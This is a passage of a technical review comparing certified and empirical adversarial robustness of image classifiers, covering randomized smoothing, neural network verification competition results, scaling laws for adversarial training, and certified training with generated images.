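Their second change is a less conservative confidence interval, so sampling reduces the certified radius less. They report that together, the two changes bring certified accuracy closer to accuracy under attack. The gain depends on a small Lipschitz constant, so the designer again has to control the network's sensitivity, which plain smoothing does not require. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) instead tries to reduce the computation sampling requires.

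In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) combine both approaches in one network, HyCAS. It uses 1-Lipschitz convolutions, random filters and noise in its attention mechanism, and its overall Lipschitz constant is at most 2. They report gains of up to about 7.3 percent in certified accuracy on chest X-rays and up to about 3.1 percent in accuracy under attack on images of skin lesions. But the certificates cover ℓ2 changes while the attacks use ℓ∞ changes, so subtracting one accuracy from the other does not give the share of inputs that are neither certified nor successfully attacked. The results therefore can't show how much of the gap between certified and empirical robustness HyCAS has closed.

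### Do such certificates provide security?

*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) argues that certificates protect deployed systems poorly. A deployed classifier receives images with no indication of whether someone has altered them. If an attacker has moved a picture of a cat far into the region that the classifier labels "dog", the altered picture can also have a large certified radius. The certificate is correct, because further small changes would not change the label, but the user may take it to mean that the label is trustworthy. The paper also objects that a certificate in one norm may offer little protection against an attack measured in another, as the conversion from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ shows.

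The best reply to the first objection is that a certificate can be useful without detecting attacks. Suppose the received image has a certified radius of 0.5, and the attacker changed the original by less than that. The original then lies inside the certified ball around the received image, so the classifier would have given it the same label. The attacker's change therefore didn't cause the label, but the classifier may already have been wrong about the original. Certified accuracy on a test set covers that risk if the images in deployment resemble it, since it counts only images the classifier labels correctly.

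This reply fails if the attacker can make larger changes. Cohen and colleagues illustrate the scale on ImageNet, where an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 brightness levels in one pixel value, 25 levels in each of 100 values, or 8 levels in each of 1,000. An attacker who sends a file to an online classifier can usually change far more than that. The limit makes sense if a person also looks at the picture and would notice a larger change. Even then, the attacker could rotate or crop the picture, which a person may accept even though the ℓ2 distance is large.

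## What divides these views, and what larger networks show

People who hold the four views agree on most of the facts. They accept that verifiers certify almost nothing on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, and that certified training usually lowers accuracy there. They disagree about what would happen if someone improved one part of the system and left the rest alone:

- Would a better verifier recover most of the gap on a fixed network?
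- Do certifiable networks gain from size and data as much as adversarially trained ones do?
- Is the accuracy lost in certified training unavoidable?

The table gives the answers that each view implies in its strongest form.

| View | A better verifier on the same network | Larger certifiable networks and more data | Accuracy lost in certified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxations are too loose | recovers most of the gap | help if the verifier can keep up | avoidable, because ordinary robust networks become provable |
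| Networks must be trained for proof | recovers little in a practical amount of time | help once training methods suit them | partly avoidable with better losses and optimisers |
| Bound-based certification has a ceiling | helps only by splitting into ever more cases | stop helping early | unavoidable for a given relaxation |
| A different guarantee is needed | matters little | help if the design limits the network's sensitivity | avoidable with another kind of network or certificate |

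### Verifiers on fixed networks

The annual VNN-COMP competition is a good test of verifiers on fixed networks. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost, and some of the networks have stayed in the competition for years. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked α,β-CROWN first among seven tools. α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, against twelve others.

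Each question in the competition consists of a network, a property such as local robustness at one image, and a time limit. A tool can prove the property, refute it with a counterexample, or leave it undecided. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on five image benchmarks, calculated from Ladner and colleagues' counts for 2026. The first four benchmarks were also in the 2025 edition. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

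| Benchmark | Parameters | Questions | Time limit (seconds) | Proven (%) | Refuted (%) | Undecided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 | 63.5 | 16.5 | 20.0 |
| TinyImageNet, residual network | 3.6 million | 200 | 100 | 69.5 | 19.0 | 11.5 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 1,200 on average | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 100 | 61.5 | 0 | 38.5 |
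| Challenging certified training | CNN7 and a wider CNN7 | 60 | 360 on average | 45.0 | 18.3 | 36.7 |

α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16 but left more than a third of the vision transformer properties undecided, even though VGG-16 has at least 1,800 times as many parameters. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. However, some of the VGG-16 properties allow changes to only one pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. Proving them does not show that anyone can certify a network of this size at the usual radii.

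### How the choice of questions affects the shares

These percentages are not certified accuracies, because the benchmarks exclude many images. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the α,β-CROWN team removed the images that plain CROWN could already certify. The team kept some images with adversarial examples, about 18 percent of the CIFAR-100 set, to catch tools that report false proofs.

The results on the remaining images support the view that relaxations are too loose. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN refuted 33 of the 200 properties and proved 127 of the other 167. On TinyImageNet, it refuted 38 and proved 139 of the other 162. Most of the images on which plain CROWN fails are therefore robust, and branch and bound can prove this in less than two minutes. However, the CIFAR-100 networks were trained with CROWN's bounds, which makes them easier to verify than adversarially trained ones.

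For the vision transformer questions, the team removed images that plain linear bounds could easily certify and images on which a PGD attack with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts succeeded. The attack filter is why nobody refuted any of these properties. The undecided 38.5 percent is a share of only the difficult cases that remained, on networks with two or three layers at a radius of just 1/255.

Kaulen chose the images for the challenging certified training benchmark by how long they took to verify. He ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For each network he then drew two images that took up to 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds and three that timed out. Timeouts make up 30 percent of the benchmark, compared with 5 percent of the full test sets.

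On the two residual-network benchmarks, the 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 158 of the CIFAR-100 questions, against 160 for α,β-CROWN, and 178 of the TinyImageNet questions, against 177. Its two developers built it in two months, mostly with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. Both tools use branch and bound on a graphics processor, so the similar totals suggest that the remaining questions are hard for this method in general.

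### Rounding errors and unchecked proofs

Because of rounding, a counterexample near the boundary may be valid in one program and invalid in another. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it with such a counterexample, and both answers could count as correct.

Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample must lie exactly inside the allowed input set. The organisers run it through the network in one fixed software environment and check the outputs:

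- If the outputs break the property exactly, the tool scores ten points, and any tool that claimed a proof loses 150.
- If the outputs break it only when the organisers allow an error of 0.0001, the tool still scores ten points, but the result does not count against a claimed proof.

Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run also rounds its numbers. Verdicts on borderline cases could therefore differ in another environment, but the fixed set-up makes the competition's verdicts reproducible.

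The organisers check counterexamples but not proofs, so a false proof is detected only if another tool refutes it. This matters most for the vision transformers, where the tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties. α,β-CROWN proved 123, and none of the remaining tools proved more than 111. ACT proved only 35 properties on CIFAR-100, and the organisers marked ten of its answers on other benchmarks as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The transformer benchmark can't show whether ACT's proofs are sound, because the benchmark's proposers had removed nearly all images with known adversarial examples. Until someone checks the proofs independently, α,β-CROWN's 61.5 percent is the safer figure.

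α,β-CROWN was not faultless either. It had one answer marked as incorrect, on a benchmark designed to hide counterexamples from ordinary attacks.

### An experiment on adversarially trained networks

A better verifier would probably close most of the gap on an adversarially trained network, if it could finish running. On small MNIST networks, exact solvers and semidefinite bounds proved nearly all the undecided images robust. No existing verifier does anything similar on an adversarially trained CNN7 at 8/255, so in practice the supporters of certified training are right for now. On networks with certified training at this radius, a perfect verifier could add only about one point.

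It is uncertain whether the pattern on small networks continues at larger sizes. A test could use a series of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, starting with a few hundred neurons and growing towards CNN7 as far as computation allows. At each size, an exact solver would run on a random sample of images that survive AutoAttack until it had decided every one. If nearly all the images are robust at every size, the gap on adversarially trained networks is mostly due to the verifier failing to prove robustness that exists. If the robust share falls as the networks grow, attacks are missing more adversarial examples, and a better verifier would close the gap partly by lowering the empirical figure.

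### Scaling laws for adversarial training

The effect of model size and training data is much better understood for accuracy under attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adversarially trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. The images came from seven generator settings that differed in quality, as measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when generated images are statistically closer to real ones.

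They then fitted formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and training data. Such formulas are called scaling laws. For perfect synthetic images, with an FID of zero, one of them is:

L = A/N^p + B/D^q + E

Here L is a test loss that combines unmodified and attacked images, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving only E, the loss that no amount of size or data can remove. B and E are higher for lower-quality images. The formula also gave accurate predictions for two generator settings that Bartoldson and colleagues had not used in the fit.

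The formula shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more data. With good synthetic images, both should grow at about the same rate, so quadrupling the computation means roughly doubling each. By this standard, the previous record network, which had 267 million parameters and scored 70.69 percent under AutoAttack, was too large for its training data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters, which scored 71.59 percent.

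With more computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained the WideResNet-94-16 that scores 73.71 percent, the empirical figure used to calculate the 37.87-point gap. But the scaling laws predict slow further progress and a plateau near 90 percent. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as training the record network. They estimate this would take 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors.

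A prediction so far beyond the data depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. Two of the formulas give similar values for the remaining loss E, 0.48 and 0.52, but both assume that the loss falls as a power of network size and amount of data. The same network still led RobustBench in April 2026, which is consistent with slow progress since 2024 but may only mean that nobody has paid for a larger training run.

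### Attacked images that no longer show their label

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that some attacked images were impossible to classify. They collected the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack and asked GPT-4 and three members of their team to label the attacked versions. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence.

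By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid. In 39 percent of these, the attack had made the image look like another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The rest showed no clear object. The usual definition of robustness is flawed because it requires a locally robust network to keep the original label even when the image no longer shows that object.

The average person's accuracy under attack would be 90.46 percent, assuming people correctly label every attacked image that the network got right. This is close to the plateau that the scaling laws predict, but the match is weak evidence because only three people took part and the attack targeted the network rather than them. Their accuracy on the unmodified versions of the 2,629 images was about 25 points higher than on the attacked versions, but they still mislabeled roughly 11 percent. About 3 of the 9.5 points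 separating people from perfect accuracy therefore come from images they mislabel even without an attack.

Invalid images do not explain the gap between certified and empirical accuracy. Removing the 727 invalid images from the test set raises the WideResNet's accuracy under attack from 73.71 to 79.49 percent. Certified accuracy would rise from 35.84 to at most 38.65 percent, the figure if none of the removed images had been certified. The gap would therefore widen from 37.9 points to at least 40.8.

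### Wider networks under certified training

The table shows how extra width affects certified accuracy in networks from the challenging certified training benchmark. Kaulen trained a standard CNN7 and a wider version at each radius with MTL-IBP. Ladner and colleagues report the first three percentages. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified share, which gives what certified accuracy would be if every timed-out image were robust.

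| Benchmark | Network | Standard (%) | Certified (%) | Timed out (%) | Highest possible certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN7 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 72.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN7 | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 74.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN7 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 36.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN7 | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 35.92 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN7 | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 30.17 |
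| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN7 | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 32.36 |

At 2/255, the wider network has higher standard accuracy than the CNN7, but its certified accuracy is almost 6 points lower and it has more than twice as many timeouts. It may still be more robust, but we can't tell without determining whether the timed-out images are robust. At 8/255, the verifier is not the obstacle, because even if every timed-out image were robust, the wider network's certified accuracy would exceed the CNN7's by less than half a point.

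Part of the difference at 2/255 could come from tuning rather than width, because a lower weight on the interval bounds would also raise standard accuracy and produce more timeouts. Two of these networks exceed AD-CERT's certified accuracy, by 0.96 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and by 0.16 points on TinyImageNet.

Verification time is probably a large part of why the seven-layer CNN7 remains the usual test network. At 1,000 seconds each, the timeouts at 2/255 alone took about 183 hours for the CNN7 and about 398 hours for the wider network. A developer who compares several training settings and random seeds has to repeat the verification for each one. Kaulen therefore considers complete verification a major bottleneck for progress in certified training.

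The usual MTL-IBP loss fails on deep networks, so adding layers causes problems in training, before verification begins. New methods also need to use the same network as older ones for their results to be comparable. As a result, researchers have rarely tried bound-based certified training on networks as large as those with the highest accuracy under attack.

### Certified training with generated images

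Generated images have helped adversarial training a great deal. *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such images also help certifiable networks. Most of the experiments used Lipschitz networks, which take little time to certify. The researchers trained SortNet and an ℓ∞-distance network for ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255, and LOT and GloroNet for ℓ2 perturbations of 36/255.

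A diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set generated the extra images. Each pass through the data used the same number of images as before, but 70 percent of them were generated. The table shows certified accuracy in percent for the longest training runs, by the number of generated images available.

| Network | Norm | None | 1 million | 5 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
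| ℓ∞-distance network | ℓ∞ | 34.00 | 37.53 | 37.20 | 37.03 |
| SortNet without dropout | ℓ∞ | 36.50 | 41.76 | 41.52 | 41.78 |
| LOT, 40 layers | ℓ2 | 64.39 | 68.93 | 69.05 | 69.03 |
| GloroNet, largest version | ℓ2 | 65.21 | 68.05 | 68.12 | 68.11 |

SortNet's 41.78 percent is 1.39 points above its earlier record, and LOT's 69.05 percent is 3.95 points above the best earlier result listed for its ℓ2 radius. The paper's introduction attributes the two gains to the wrong norms. The new SortNet result narrows the gap between empirical and certified accuracy at 8/255 from 33.32 to 31.93 points when any architecture is allowed.

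Nearly all the benefit comes from the first million generated images. By contrast, Altstidl and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two adversarially trained WideResNets gained another 2.65 and 2.52 points when the number of images rose from 1 million to 100 million.

They attribute the early levelling-off to overfitting, which dropout usually limits by randomly disabling parts of a network during training. Without generated images, removing dropout from SortNet widened the difference between training and test accuracy from 4.16 to 12.89 percentage points and lowered certified accuracy, but with generated images, removing it raised certified accuracy. Across their networks, certified accuracy tended to improve more when the generated images closed more of the difference between training and test accuracy, so further images help little once that difference is almost gone.

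Larger networks raised certified accuracy only slightly. With generated images, LOT's best certified accuracy rose from 68.07 percent with 10 layers to 68.66 with 20 and 69.05 with 40. GloroNet's rose from 66.60 percent for the smallest version to 68.12 for the largest. These are single training runs, and Altstidl and colleagues estimate that details such as the random seed can change the result by 0.5 to 1 point. On RobustBench, the 70-layer network's accuracy under attack was 7.60 points higher than that of the 18-layer network trained on the same images, but its layers were also wider, and the attacks used a different norm from the certified results.

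### Why MTL-IBP collapsed on generated images

Altstidl and colleagues also tried generated images with MTL-IBP at 8/255, with far worse results. With 260 passes through the data, certified accuracy fell from 35.08 percent without generated images to 32.04 percent with 100,000 and to zero with 5 million. Over the same range, standard accuracy rose from 53.69 to 94.60 percent. They conclude that MTL-IBP cannot benefit from generated data.

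The collapse looks more like a fault in the training set-up than an effect of the data. A standard accuracy of 94.60 percent is typical of ordinary training, and simple attacks quickly found adversarial examples for the networks with zero certified accuracy. A network that had minimised the MTL-IBP loss, with half the weight on interval bounds, would be harder to attack. One possible cause is that the schedule never raised the training radius as intended.

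The smaller declines are more informative. With 520 passes and 200,000 generated images, certified accuracy fell from 35.95 to 33.05 percent, while standard accuracy rose from 54.68 to 57.34 percent. Reducing the influence of the interval bounds would have a similar effect, so retuning their weight might recover the loss. Altstidl and colleagues also stopped many verification runs after 24 hours, although some would have needed up to two weeks.

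### A scaling law for certified accuracy

On CIFAR-10, certifiable networks have gained less from greater size and more data than adversarially trained ones, which favours the view that there is a ceiling. The evidence is strongest for the number of generated images and weakest for the size of bound-trained networks, where it rests on a few wide CNN7s. On ImageNet, LipNeXt improves steadily with width, which suggests that the small size of CIFAR-10 may be part of the problem.

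Repeating Bartoldson and colleagues' study with certified training would settle this. Researchers would train networks of many sizes on datasets of many sizes, retune the interval weight for each combination, and record both certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. If the fitted curve for certified accuracy levels off far below 90 percent, more computation will not close the gap, but if it rises at a similar rate from a lower start, certified training mainly lacks scale.

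Verification would make this study take much longer than the original. SortNet would avoid that problem because it can certify a whole test set in seconds. But the computation needed to train it grows with the square of its width, which is why Altstidl and colleagues did not enlarge their ℓ∞ networks.

### Whether the lost accuracy is unavoidable

Some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable for any robust classifier. Altstidl and colleagues mention work suggesting that the Bayes error limits certified accuracy. This is the error that even the best possible classifier makes because some images could belong to more than one class. The invalid images in Bartoldson and colleagues' study are probably examples of such images. But if the limit is near 90 percent, it is far too high to explain certified accuracies of about 40 percent.

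Some of the accuracy loss that earlier comparisons attributed to certification itself comes from the choice of training settings and is avoidable. Training with generated images raised the standard accuracy of the 40-layer LOT network from 76.62 to 81.42 percent and its certified accuracy by almost 5 points. At 8/255, Kaulen's CNN7 has 3.50 points more standard accuracy than AD-CERT's student and only 0.35 points less certified accuracy.

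SortNet's errors suggest that it is less sensitive to its input than it needs to be. Altstidl and colleagues sorted the test images by whether the network labelled them correctly and whether its margin guaranteed that label within 8/255. For SortNet with generated images, about 21 percent of all test images had a wrong label that was guaranteed. For LOT, at its much smaller radius, the share was about 7 percent. Many other images had guarantees far beyond the required radius. Altstidl and colleagues suggest training with a smaller radius on images that are already very robust, which might let the network correct some of its mistakes.

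At 8/255, extra width, generated images and better losses have not yet recovered most of the lost accuracy. This is consistent with either a ceiling on what these networks can achieve or an optimiser that can't find good certifiable networks. Training on a task with a known solution could separate the two. One could take a finished certifiable network, use it to label a large number of generated images, and keep only those where a verifier certifies its answer. The original network then certifies every remaining image, so a solution exists for that architecture. One would train a new network of the same architecture from random weights on part of these images and test it on the rest. If it falls far short of full certified accuracy even with plenty of data, the optimiser is the problem, and may also explain the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10. If it succeeds, gradient descent can find certifiable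 networks where they exist, and a real ceiling for networks of that size becomes more likely.
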